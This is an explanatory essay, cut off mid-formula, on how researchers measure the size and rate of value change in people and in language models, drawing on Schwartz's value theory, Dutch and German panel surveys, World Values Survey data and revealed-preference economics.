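# Measuring how much and how fast values change in people and AI models

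## What counts as a change in values

Values are the broad aims that people treat as important throughout their lives, such as security, independence or the welfare of others. Psychologists have measured them by questionnaire since 1931. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) credits Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon with putting forward the first psychological theory of values that year. Researchers can see which aims have gained or lost importance by giving the same people the same questionnaire years apart. They now run similar tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models' answers to moral and political questions can shift during training.

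Researchers want to know how far and how quickly values change in people and AI models. Both measurements depend on what counts as a change in values, because a person or model that changes its mind about the facts, or about the meaning of a word, can give the same answers as one whose values have changed.

### Values, attitudes and preferences

Most current work starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Someone who values security, for example, does so at work, at home and when voting. Most people approve of most values, so the interesting differences are in which values they put first when values conflict. Schwartz (2022) emphasizes this relative importance because almost any action serves one value and works against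 another. A *value profile* is a list of numbers that records how important each of a fixed set of values is to a person, group or model.

An attitude is a like or dislike of a particular thing, which can be as concrete as a mosquito or as broad as capitalism (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021, *Attitudes and Values*). Attitudes can be negative, whereas values are mostly positive, and attitudes matter less to how people see themselves. Attitudes are related to values, so people who care more about everyone's welfare, for example, tend to think better of immigrants. But the link is weak when people don't see an attitude as an expression of the value, and an attitude can easily change without the value changing. A voter may turn against a tax after learning that officials steal the proceeds, yet care about equality as much as before.

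The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". X and Y can be toothpastes or careers, and putting kindness above status is a very general preference. Beliefs, which concern how things are, shape most everyday preferences, and this makes it harder to tell whether a change in preference is a change in values.

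### When a changed belief looks like a changed value

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well switch brands. Her preference in toothpaste has then changed, though she still wants healthy teeth. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences, which depend on information, from the fundamental preferences underneath them. Someone offered a choice of two lottery tickets won't care which she gets. If she learns that the left one has won, she will care a great deal, though she wanted a winning ticket all along.

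A change in beliefs can look like a change in values. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a student deciding whether to apply to a university. Acceptance is worth 20 to her after the effort of applying, rejection is worth −10 because the effort is wasted, and not applying is worth 0. She puts her chance of acceptance at 40%, so the expected value of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, and she applies. If she lowers her estimate to 30%, the expected value becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, and she doesn't apply. She also doesn't apply if her estimate stays at 40% but university appeals to her less, so that acceptance is worth only 14, because the expected value is then 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × (−10) = −0.4. An observer who sees only that she didn't apply can't tell whether she changed her mind about the odds or about what she wants, and would have to ask her what she thinks her chances are.

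The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took this much further in 1977, arguing that changes in information, prices and incomes could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising without any change in preferences. If they were right about everything, there would be no change in fundamental wants to measure. That seems too strong. Children lose interest in their favourite games as they grow up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls it strange to claim that only their beliefs about the games have changed. Still, the argument gives anyone measuring values a good reason to check first whether a belief has changed.

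The words for values change meaning too. According to TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, privacy used to be about a person's own space and is now mainly about personal data. People living at the same time can also understand a word differently. When Hanel and colleagues asked people in Brazil, India and the UK for situations in which equality matters, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay or ending racism. It was rare for more than half the participants in a country to give the same example for a value.

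Health researchers, who ask patients to rate their own lives before and after an illness, call these problems response shift. The review *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* uses a three-part definition. In recalibration, the patient's internal scale changes, so a 4 no longer means what it used to. In reconceptualization, the patient comes to understand the thing being rated differently. In reprioritization, the patient changes how much each component matters. All three can change the score, but only reprioritization is a change in values in the sense used here.

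### Schwartz's ten values and their circle

Researchers need a fixed list of values to compare profiles. Schwartz's list has ten, which he derives from people's biological needs, the demands of getting along with others, and what groups need to survive.

| Value | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and the gratification of the senses |
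| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards of competence |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break social rules |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one deals with often |
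| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

Is the list complete? Schwartz concedes that no test could settle it. Researchers in 18 countries did add items that they thought were missing, and found no further basic value. (Schwartz has since cut the same ground more finely, into 19 values.)

The table follows the order in which Schwartz arranges the values around a circle, so the last value, universalism, sits next to the first, self-direction. Neighbouring values share a motive. Power and achievement, for example, both serve a person's own standing, so pursuing one tends to help the other. Values on opposite sides conflict in two main ways. Power and achievement oppose universalism and benevolence, while self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism shares elements of both stimulation and achievement. Samples from 67 nations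 fit this structure.

Two values are opposites, in the sense used here, when acting on one tends to mean giving up some of the other. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, by Bardi, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of an employee whose boss asks her to do something she objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but gives up some self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. She can consistently value both sides highly, but the conflict will keep recurring, and Bardi and colleagues expect her to resolve it over time by giving up one side. They therefore predicted that when a value becomes more important to someone, its neighbours should gain slightly and its opposites should lose importance. Four longitudinal studies, including one of 811 high school students in Germany and neighbouring countries, found this pattern.

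Such results are harder to interpret because researchers often subtract each respondent's average over all values from the score for each value. The resulting *centred scores* always add up to zero, so a rise in one forces a fall in at least one other. The arithmetic doesn't determine which values fall, so a fall concentrated on the opposite side of the circle is still informative.

### Three kinds of change

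Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate the importance of security at 2, 3 and 4, and some years later at 3, 4 and 5. Their average has risen from 3 to 4. A rise or fall in a group's average score on a value is called a *mean-level change*. Ana still cares least about security and Chloe most. *Rank-order stability* measures how far people keep their places relative to one another, usually as a correlation between their scores at the two dates, which here is 1.

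Now suppose the later ratings are 4, 3 and 2. The average is still 3, so there is no mean-level change, but Ana and Chloe have swapped places and the correlation is −1. Anyone looking only at the average would miss this. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) describes the same situation in a population where benevolence becomes more important to half the people and less important to the rest. Looking only at the correlation can also miss a change. Bardi and colleagues note that psychologists called values stable mainly because scores at two dates correlated well, but the correlation can be high even when everyone moves in the same direction.

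*Profile stability*, which psychologists also call ipsative stability, is how far one person keeps the same order of priorities among her own values. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, distinguish it from rank-order stability with an example. Rank-order stability is about whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and profile stability is about whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. In the first story, Ben's security score went from 3 to 4, but he stayed in the middle of the three friends. If he rated stimulation at 3.5 both times, security has overtaken stimulation among his own values, and he might now choose differently between a safe job and an exciting one.

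The three measures can give different results, and they do in real data. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed a Dutch panel for twelve years and found an average correlation of 0.61 for profiles and 0.44 for rank order. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* compared how stable the values of six language models, all long since superseded, were when the format of the surrounding text changed. OpenAssistant was the most stable by mean level, a version of GPT-3.5 by rank order, and a fine-tuned LLaMa model by profile.

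### Magnitude and rate

*Magnitude* is the size of the difference between two measurements, whatever the time between them. Measuring it for a group requires deciding what to average. In the first story, everyone moved by one point. In the second, Ana and Chloe moved two points each in opposite directions and Ben didn't move, so individuals moved 1.33 points on average. The group average changed more in the first story, but individuals moved further in the second. Which figure to use depends on the question: a forecast of a country's elections might need the group average, while a claim that someone is no longer the person she was is about her profile.

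*Rate* is magnitude divided by a stated unit of time. A one-point rise over ten years is a rate of 0.1 points a year, and the same rise over two years is 0.5. The measured rate also depends on the survey dates. The importance of security rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then fell back to its earlier level, according to a study that Bardi and colleagues cite. Surveys just before and just after the attacks would show a fast change, while surveys just before and some years after would show almost none. Steinert makes a related point about priming, in which an unnoticed cue brings a value to mind. Priming can raise the value's importance for the moment but probably has no lasting effect. Two measurements can establish that scores differ, but it takes at least a third to find out whether the difference lasted.

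### How developers train a language model

The natural unit of time for a language model is the training step. The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. In pre-training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the word or fragment that came next. Each adjustment is one step. What the writers of that text cared about may leave some trace in the parameters, though nobody intended it to.

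Post-training follows, usually beginning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect instructions with example responses and train the model to imitate those responses by making them more probable. The next step is *preference optimization*, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. People or another model choose the response they prefer in each pair, and developers adjust the model to favour it. One common method first trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then tunes the language model to produce responses that score highly, while limiting how much it changes. Another, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

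A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved one every 500 steps when they fine-tuned models on one dataset and every 100 steps on another. With checkpoints, a researcher can ask the model from step 500 and the model from step 5,000 the same questions, in the same words, as often as she likes. Research on people has no equivalent, because a psychologist who didn't ask about tradition in 2008 can't go back and ask.

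### What "a model's values" can mean

The easiest place to look for a change in values is a model's answers. Bhatia and colleagues treat values as the positions behind a model's responses to questions of judgment, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They sort the responses into support, neutral and oppose, and track the proportions from checkpoint to checkpoint. In psychologists' terms, a position on immigration is closer to an attitude than to a value, so the earlier warnings apply. A shift towards "neutral" could even be just a change in the model's style of answering. When Bhatia and colleagues trained models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the models became more neutral on many topics. The researchers suspect this happened because the responses in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give noncommittal answers.

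A model's answers also depend on the conversation that came before them. Kovač and colleagues let models chat briefly about chess, jokes, poetry, history or grammar and then gave them Schwartz's questionnaire. They correlated the value profiles from different topics, as psychologists correlate profiles from different dates. The average correlation was 0.84 for the steadiest model, a version of Mixtral, and 0.17 for the basic version of LLaMa-2-70b. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones. But researchers comparing checkpoints of any model can mistake an effect of context for an effect of training unless the conversations before the questions are the same.

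A second approach is to look at choices. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what an agent chooses rather than what it says about itself. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Researchers can offer a model a series of options and record what it picks, so they don't have to rely on its self-description. But as with the student and her application, the model's picks may change because its information has changed, even if its values haven't.

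Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a response. A "value" would then be an internal pattern that correlates with a priority and helps cause the output to reflect it.

Whether a model holds values as people do depends on what holding a value requires. Schwartz describes values as beliefs bound up with feeling, so on his definition a system without feelings would have none. Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, so on their view the answer depends on whether a model has mental states. Functionalists identify preferences by the role they play in producing behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of functionalism that covers animals and machines as well as people. The dispute is unresolved, but researchers don't need to settle it to compare a model's pattern of answers,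 choices or activations at two checkpoints, provided they say which of these they measured.

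## Surveys that track value change in individuals and societies

Researchers track how people's values change by asking them the same questions repeatedly, in some cases for more than 25 years. People answer by rating single words or short portraits, so the results depend a good deal on the questionnaire, the scoring and the statistical model. Two teams that analysed the same Dutch survey disagree about why generations differ and whether older adults' values still change.

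### The Rokeach and Schwartz questionnaires

In the 1970s the social psychologist Milton Rokeach drew up a list of 36 values. Half are life goals, such as freedom, equality or an exciting life, and half are ways of behaving, such as honest, polite or obedient. People who took the original Rokeach Value Survey ranked the values in each half by importance. Schwartz started from this list when he built his own theory (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025, *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*). He added items for neglected values such as power and tradition, put a short explanation after each word, and had people rate the items instead of ranking them.

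The LISS panel, a long-running internet survey of Dutch households, still uses Rokeach's list, but its members rate each item from 1 (very unimportant) to 7 (very important). They see only the words themselves, in Dutch. Some items lost meaning in translation. "Family security" became "the family". "Inner harmony" has a literal Dutch equivalent, but Dutch people don't commonly use it.

Abstract words are hard to rate, especially for children, so Schwartz and his colleagues devised the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which uses short descriptions of people, such as "She likes surprises. It is important to her to have an exciting life." Respondents judge how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Researchers reverse the scale so that a high score means a strong resemblance, then average the scores for portraits that belong to the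 same value. The standard version has 40 portraits, and the European Social Survey uses 21.

With either questionnaire, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their rating of each value. This is called centring, and it adjusts for differences in how people use the scale. Suppose Dirk gives security a 6 and stimulation a 4, and averages 5 over all values. Emma gives them 7 and 5 and averages 6. Judging by the raw ratings, Emma cares more about both, but she may just tend to give higher numbers. After centring, both people score +1 on security and −1 on stimulation. Centring also fits Schwartz's emphasis on the relative importance of values.

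The Dutch list has more items for universalism and benevolence than for self-direction, so a plain average of all items would mostly reflect how people feel about justice and kindness. To prevent this, Smallenbroek and colleagues first average the items within each value and then average the values.

Centring hides any change that raises or lowers all values together. For example, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) found that the Dutch rated every value lower when unemployment was high and higher when the economy was growing. If only priorities count, a recession that lowers every rating by the same amount does not count as a change in values.

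### A starting level and a slope

Someone with seven surveys of the same people could subtract the first score from the last, but that would waste the five in between. A latent growth curve uses all of them by fitting a line to each person's scores:

score = starting level + slope × years since the first survey + deviation in that year

The starting level and the slope are "latent" because nobody observes them directly. Researchers estimate their averages, how much individuals vary around them, and whether traits such as education or generation are associated with a higher start or a steeper slope.

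Leijen and colleagues fitted such a model to the Dutch panel. For stimulation, the reference person is a woman without higher education from the Silent Generation (born 1925–1945). Her centred score starts at −1.392, and her slope of 0.008 a year is too small to distinguish from zero. Being a Millennial (born 1980–1992) raises the starting score by 0.977 and lowers the slope by 0.054. A Millennial woman of average age for her generation, also without higher education, starts at −0.415 and falls by 0.046 a year, reaching about −0.97 after twelve years.

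Individuals vary a lot around that line. The model implies a standard deviation in slopes of nearly 0.04 a year. A Millennial one standard deviation above the average slope would have lost almost no interest in excitement, while one a standard deviation below would have lost it nearly twice as fast as average.

### Twelve years of Dutch answers

Leijen and colleagues kept only the people who had answered the values questions in all seven waves they used: 2008, 2009, 2011, 2013, 2014, 2017 and 2020. That left 1,599 people, aged 16 to 84 at the start. The table shows how stable their values were from 2008 to 2020.

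| Generation | People | Average age in 2008 | Profile stability | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Generation (born 1925–1945) | 285 | 68 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Baby-boomers (1946–1964) | 865 | 54 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Generation X (1965–1979) | 343 | 37 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Millennials (1980–1992) | 106 | 21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Everyone | 1,599 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Millennials changed most on both measures and Baby-boomers least. Individual profile stability varied widely around the average, however. Half of the people scored above 0.70, a quarter scored below 0.47, and one scored −0.97, an almost complete reversal of priorities. That person may have had a conversion, but misreading the scale in one of the two years would produce the same score.

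Rank-order stability averaged 0.53 between neighbouring waves, which were one to three years apart. If the shortfall from a perfect correlation were all lasting change that accumulated from wave to wave, the correlation across all six gaps would be about 0.53⁶, or 0.02. The actual correlation over the full twelve years was 0.44, about twenty times as high. Most of the apparent change between neighbouring waves must therefore be temporary fluctuation or measurement error, which researchers can correct for.

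Stability also differed between values. Over the twelve years, people's rank relative to others was most stable on self-direction (0.48) and least stable on power (0.38), which Leijen and colleagues measured with a single item, "social recognition". Among Millennials, however, self-direction was one of the least stable values (0.27), evidently because people in their twenties had not yet settled into being more or less independent-minded.

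On average, benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security became more important to Millennials, while stimulation and power became less important. Generation X and Baby Boomers changed in the same direction on most of these values, but by smaller amounts. Achievement, conformity and hedonism didn't change significantly in any generation.

Hedonism scores are the best evidence for a real difference between generations. In the Dutch data, the average centred score in 2008 was 0.60 among Millennials and 0.08 in the Silent Generation, and neither changed as the two groups aged twelve years. This suggests that older people may never have cared as much about pleasure. Earlier researchers, who compared people of different ages at a single date, had concluded that people care less about it as they grow old.

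Leijen and colleagues conclude that differences in adults' values come mainly from generation, with some change as people age, mostly among the young. Their own results for stimulation, the value placed on excitement, suggest otherwise. In 2008, Millennials averaged −0.38 at age 21, and Generation X averaged −0.79 at 37. By 2020, when Millennials were about 33, their average on the fitted slope was around −0.95, already lower than Generation X's had been at 37. Ageing could explain the decline, or something about the 2010s that affected several generations at once.

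### The same panel with more people and a different model

Smallenbroek and Stanciu returned to the LISS panel with a broader sample. They included anyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered enough of the values questions at least once between 2008 and 2019. The sample had 10,860 people, observed 3.1 times on average. Their growth model allowed the yearly change to vary with a person's age on joining the panel. It also included gender, ten birth cohorts, the unemployment rate and economic growth.

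The researchers found that values keep changing across the whole age range. Universalism rose at every age, by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. Stimulation and achievement fell among younger adults, but this decline shrank to zero with age. Benevolence and conformity did not change on average, because increases among younger adults offset decreases among older ones. Apart from hedonism, few values differed much between cohorts.

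Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of the variation in scores lies within individuals over time, but this figure includes the effects of careless answers and passing moods. Differences between people's slopes, the rates at which their scores rise or fall over time, come closer to measuring lasting change, and they explain only one to two per cent of the variation.

The findings of the two studies overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that values changed fastest among the young, that stimulation became less important, and that generations differed in how much they valued hedonism. The studies differ on whether older adults' values still change, and on whether age or generation explains most of the differences between young and old. Several choices of method could explain these disagreements.

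The two studies may differ partly because of who took part. Leijen and colleagues included only people who answered the values questions every time, which was 24% of those who answered them in 2008. This group was older on average than the full panel (50 against 46) and slightly better educated. Smallenbroek and Stanciu suspect that people with strong social values are more willing to keep filling in surveys. The Silent Generation group had only 285 people, so a slow drift could easily go undetected. The older people in the two studies also differed in age. The Silent Generation was already between 63 and 83 in 2008, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu left out everyone over 70. Both results could be right if values keep changing until about 70 and then settle.

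The models also treat age differently. A person's age is the current year minus the year of birth, so the effects of ageing, historical period and generation can't all be separated without an extra assumption. Leijen and colleagues compared ages only within each generation, and their model attributed the rest of the gap between young and old to generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used one age scale for everyone. Because new members joined the panel over the years, they could compare people born at different times who had joined at the same age. This gives them somewhat better grounds for attributing differences to age, though neither study has followed anyone from 25 to 70.

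Then there is the scoring. The two teams sorted the same words into different values:

| Item in the Dutch list | Leijen and colleagues | Smallenbroek and Stanciu |
|---|---|---|
| Social recognition | Power | Achievement |
| Freedom | Self-direction | Universalism |
| Wisdom | Universalism | Self-direction |
| A world of beauty | Universalism | Stimulation |

This clears up some apparent contradictions. Leijen and colleagues found that power fell and achievement held steady, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that achievement fell. Both results may come from people caring less about social recognition. Similarly, self-direction rose when it included freedom, independence and self-respect, but didn't change when it consisted of creativity and wisdom. So a finding that the Dutch increasingly value self-direction can depend on whether freedom is counted as part of it.

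### Two German panels

Longer records exist in Germany. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues followed 242 peace activists and sympathizers for 18 years, from an average age of 28 in 1999 to 46 in 2017. They compared this group with 7,833 West Germans of similar birth years in a representative household panel, which covered 26 years, from an average age of 21 in 1990 to 45 in 2016. They grouped the ten values into Schwartz's four broader ones: self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), self-enhancement (power and achievement), conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism).

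In both panels, conservation rose most, self-transcendence rose a little and self-enhancement fell. On the activists' nine-point scale, conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16. On the household panel's four-point scale, conservation rose by about 0.4 and openness fell by about the same amount. Most of this change happened between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties.

Among the activists, openness fell from 4.76 in 1999 to 4.58 in 2009, then returned to 4.76 by 2017. Surveys taken only in 1999 and 2017 would have shown no change, while surveys that ended in 2009 would have shown a steady decline. A straight growth line would also have missed the dip. Smallenbroek and colleagues added a squared term for time, which lets the line bend.

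The household panel was not designed to measure Schwartz's values, however. Its members rated life goals such as career success, travel and having children. To check whether these goals could stand in for the broader values, Smallenbroek and colleagues gave another 1,027 Germans the life-goal questions, the activists' questionnaire and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They plotted the items so that those with similar answer patterns lay close together, and the goals mostly fell in the expected areas. But "conservation" in the household panel consists of a happy partnership and having children. These goals can be expected to matter more to people of 35 than to people of 21, so a rise in them is weak evidence of greater respect for tradition or social order.

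The panels make it hard to believe that values are fixed by the age of 25, as many researchers have assumed. Smallenbroek and colleagues go further and conclude that individual values never stop developing, but their data can't support this because they follow people only into their mid-forties. The participants were also all born within about a dozen years of each other and lived through reunification and the financial crisis at similar ages, so the data can't separate the effects of getting older from the effects of living through those years.

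### Opposed values move in opposite directions

In both German panels, self-transcendence rose relative to self-enhancement, as Bardi and colleagues would predict. Centring can't explain this result, because the German figures are raw ratings, which could all have risen together.

Bardi and colleagues also did not centre scores in their study of 135 Australian adults, who repeatedly picked the most and least important value from sets of six and did so again two years later. The researchers subtracted each person's earlier scores from the later ones and plotted the changes so that values that had moved together lay close to each other. The plot roughly matched Schwartz's circle, as it had for German-speaking teenagers after nine months and for British students after three months and after a year. No group's plot matched it exactly. Among the Australians, for example, the social side of universalism,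 such as equality and world peace, moved with security, although the theory places them well apart.

Dutch Millennials are another awkward case, because security and self-direction both became more important to them even though the two values sit on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. The gains may have come from different people, but we can't tell from averages for a whole generation.

Bardi and colleagues also asked the Australians about events such as a death in the family or a change of school, and scored each event by how disruptive it tends to be. People with more eventful lives changed their values more (a correlation of 0.25), and older people changed slightly less (−0.15). Age was unrelated to the number of disruptive events in this group, so quieter lives don't explain why older participants changed less.

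If conflicts between values push people to change, those with the most conflicted values should change most. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, using 13 samples of children and adolescents from seven cultures, 7,126 in all. They placed each child on a map of the ten values, close to the ones the child rated highly. A child who prizes both obedience and independence is hard to place, because these lie on opposite sides of the map. They measured the incoherence of a child's values by how poorly the child fit on the map.

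Children whose values were less coherent at the start tended to change more later. Of 88 correlations between incoherence and later change, 80 were positive and statistically significant. The pooled correlations were between 0.15 and 0.20 when incoherence was measured against Schwartz's theoretical circle of values, and between 0.29 and 0.40 when it was measured against the pattern in the answers of the child's own sample. Later change therefore seems more strongly related to differing from one's peers than to departing from the theory.

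Random answering could explain part of this. A seven-year-old who answers at random both times will look incoherent the first time and seem to have changed by the second. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how reliably each child answers. Even then, a child's values might be incoherent because they were already changing.

### Do people change, or does the population?

A country's average values can shift even if no individual's values change, because older people die and younger people who grew up under different conditions take their place. Sociologists call this *cohort replacement*, where a cohort is the people born in a given period.

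Suppose half of a country's adults are old and half are young, and 30% of the old and 50% of the young accept divorce. Overall acceptance is then 40%. Some decades later, the old have died, the young have grown old, and an equally large new generation has grown up in which 70% accept divorce. If the survivors have kept their opinions, overall acceptance has risen 20 points to 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

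If acceptance among the survivors also rose, from 50% to 60%, the overall figure would be 65%, a rise of 25 points. The survivors make up half the population and their acceptance rose by 10 points, so they contributed 5 points of the overall rise. Replacement contributed the other 20, half of the 40-point difference between the newcomers and the people who died.

This calculation doesn't require surveying the same individuals twice. The World Values Survey, which has covered a growing number of countries since 1981, interviews different people each time, but a researcher can compare people born in the 1960s who answered in 1990 with others born in that decade who answered in 2020. This comparison can't detect individual changes that cancel out within a cohort.

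To see whether individuals change their minds, researchers need to follow the same people over time. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used the American General Social Survey, which questioned the same people three times, to compare two accounts of adult opinion. In the "active updating" account, people revise their views as they meet new information, while in the "settled dispositions" account, they form their views early and afterwards only fluctuate around them.

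Surveying the same people three times can help distinguish lasting change from temporary variation around a settled view. Suppose a woman answers 2 in the first survey and 4 in the second. The best guess for her third answer is 4 if she has changed her mind for good, but 3 if she has a settled view of about 3 and was in different moods. In the second case, her first answer is as useful for the prediction as her second. Across 183 attitudes and behaviours, Kiley and Vaisey found somewhat more support for settled views than for lasting change. Most of the change they observed was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was more common among younger people and on high-profile issues such as gay rights.

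However, each person was in the survey for only about four years. Universalism in the Netherlands rose by 0.02 standard deviations a year, and the resulting change of 0.08 over four years would be almost invisible among ordinary fluctuations. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, analyzed six long-running panels and found that adults do change persistently, although these changes are small next to the stable differences between people. Lersch also found large fluctuations from year to year, much as the Dutch correlations suggest. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers treating the two accounts as rivals and asking whether people change, when they should ask how much. That seems right, because small lasting changes are compatible with both sets of results, and they can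 still shift a country's values if most people drift in the same direction.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, analyzed answers to 56 World Values Survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They fitted two models to each question. The first predicts people's answers from their birth cohort alone, and the second also lets each cohort's average rise or fall over time. Their measure, τ (tau), is the variation explained by the first model divided by the variation explained by the second. It is close to 1 if cohorts never change, and close to 0 if all cohorts start from the same place and move together.

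Tau, which is easily misread as the share of a trend that replacement caused, can be high even when replacement caused little of it. Suppose generations disagree sharply about divorce, and within a few years everyone becomes ten points more accepting. Birth cohort would still explain most of the variation in answers, so τ would be high, even though nearly all of the rise came from people changing their minds.

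Most of the 56 answers barely changed in four decades. The most consistent exception was whether homosexuality is justifiable. In the United States, τ for that question was about 0.67, so allowing cohorts to change improved the prediction considerably. Confidence in institutions and views on raising children tended to change within cohorts. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also had 802 people rate how hard it would be for their compatriots to discuss each question. Harder topics, such as suicide and abortion, tended to have a higher τ, possibly because people rarely reconsider views they don't often discuss, but the effect was modest.

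### Countries have grown apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured whether countries' values are becoming more or less alike. They analysed 40 questions from seven waves of the World Values Survey, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they rescaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and calculated the standard deviation of those averages. If three countries average 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.1. If they later average 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, it rises 100% to 0.2.

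Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. The standard deviation between countries rose most, by 141%, on whether homosexuality is justifiable. It rose by 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. All four questions involve a conflict between individual freedom and the demands of the group. Answers to questions closely tied to religion and tradition in general didn't diverge more than answers to other questions.

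In some cases, countries moved in opposite directions. In Australia, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% when the survey first reached the country to 18% in the latest survey. In Pakistan, it rose from 32% to 49%. Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

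The 141% figure needs some caution because few countries took part in the early waves. Jackson and Medvedev's analysis of which countries resemble each other uses 11 countries from the first wave and 52 from the last. A larger and more varied group will tend to differ more, so they also followed 33 countries that provided data in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Those countries had also moved further from the world's typical answers by the 2000s, so the divergence itself is not an artefact of which countries joined. But the check doesn't provide a corrected figure to replace the 141%.

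It also shows that the divergence slowed, with no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s. On the questions where countries had diverged most, the spread between them grew mainly over the first five waves and then levelled off.

Richer European countries hold more unusual values than poorer ones, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link between wealth and unusual values in Asia or Africa. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike in their values. The standardized coefficient relating geographical closeness to similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Rich East Asian countries such as South Korea and Singapore now resemble each other more than rich Western countries such as New Zealand and the Netherlands do.

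## Inferring changed values from people's choices

Questionnaire answers depend on how people interpret the wording and use the scale. Economists instead infer preferences from what people buy or what they choose in experiments. They can sometimes prove that no stable set of tastes fits a person's purchases, but they can't tell from the purchases which taste changed or whether any deeper value did. Experiments let them offer everyone the same options, but people's choices vary so much from one occasion to the next that questionnaires often give more consistent results.

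### Purchases that no stable taste can explain

Suppose Nora buys only coffee and bread. In spring, a coffee and a loaf each cost 1, and she buys 2 coffees and 8 loaves. In autumn, a coffee costs 2 and a loaf still costs 1, and she buys 6 coffees and 2 loaves.

| | Cost of 2 coffees and 8 loaves | Cost of 6 coffees and 2 loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Spring prices | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Autumn prices | 12 | 14 (bought) |

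In spring, Nora spent 10 on 2 coffees and 8 loaves when she could have bought 6 coffees and 2 loaves for 8, so she must have preferred the bundle with more bread. In autumn, she spent 14 on 6 coffees and 2 loaves, although her spring bundle would have cost only 12. If she buys what she likes best and would rather have more than less, her tastes must have changed, because she could afford each bundle when she chose the other. The rise in her coffee drinking wouldn't prove this by itself, since a pay rise could have caused it.

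With more than two purchases, economists also look for circular contradictions, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They call the full rule the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference. Purchases that obey it always fit some stable set of tastes.

The person's tastes may still have changed. Suppose Nora's budget had doubled to 20 by autumn and she had bought 6 coffees and 8 loaves. That bundle would have cost 14 in spring, when she had only 10 to spend, so we can't tell from her spring choice how much she liked it. Her purchases would obey the rule whether or not her tastes had changed. When incomes grow quickly, this can happen year after year.

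### The smallest change in taste that would fit

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, developed a way to calculate how far tastes must have moved when purchases break the rule. They divide a person's satisfaction in each period into two parts:

satisfaction = v(everything she buys) + α × amount of good 1

The function v, her base utility, never changes. The taste term α can differ from period to period, and a positive α means that each unit of good 1 gives her more satisfaction than her base tastes would. The purchases fit if there are numbers v, α and λ for each period such that, for every pair of periods s and t:

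v(s) − v(t) + α(t) × (good 1 in s − good 1 in t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, at period t's prices)

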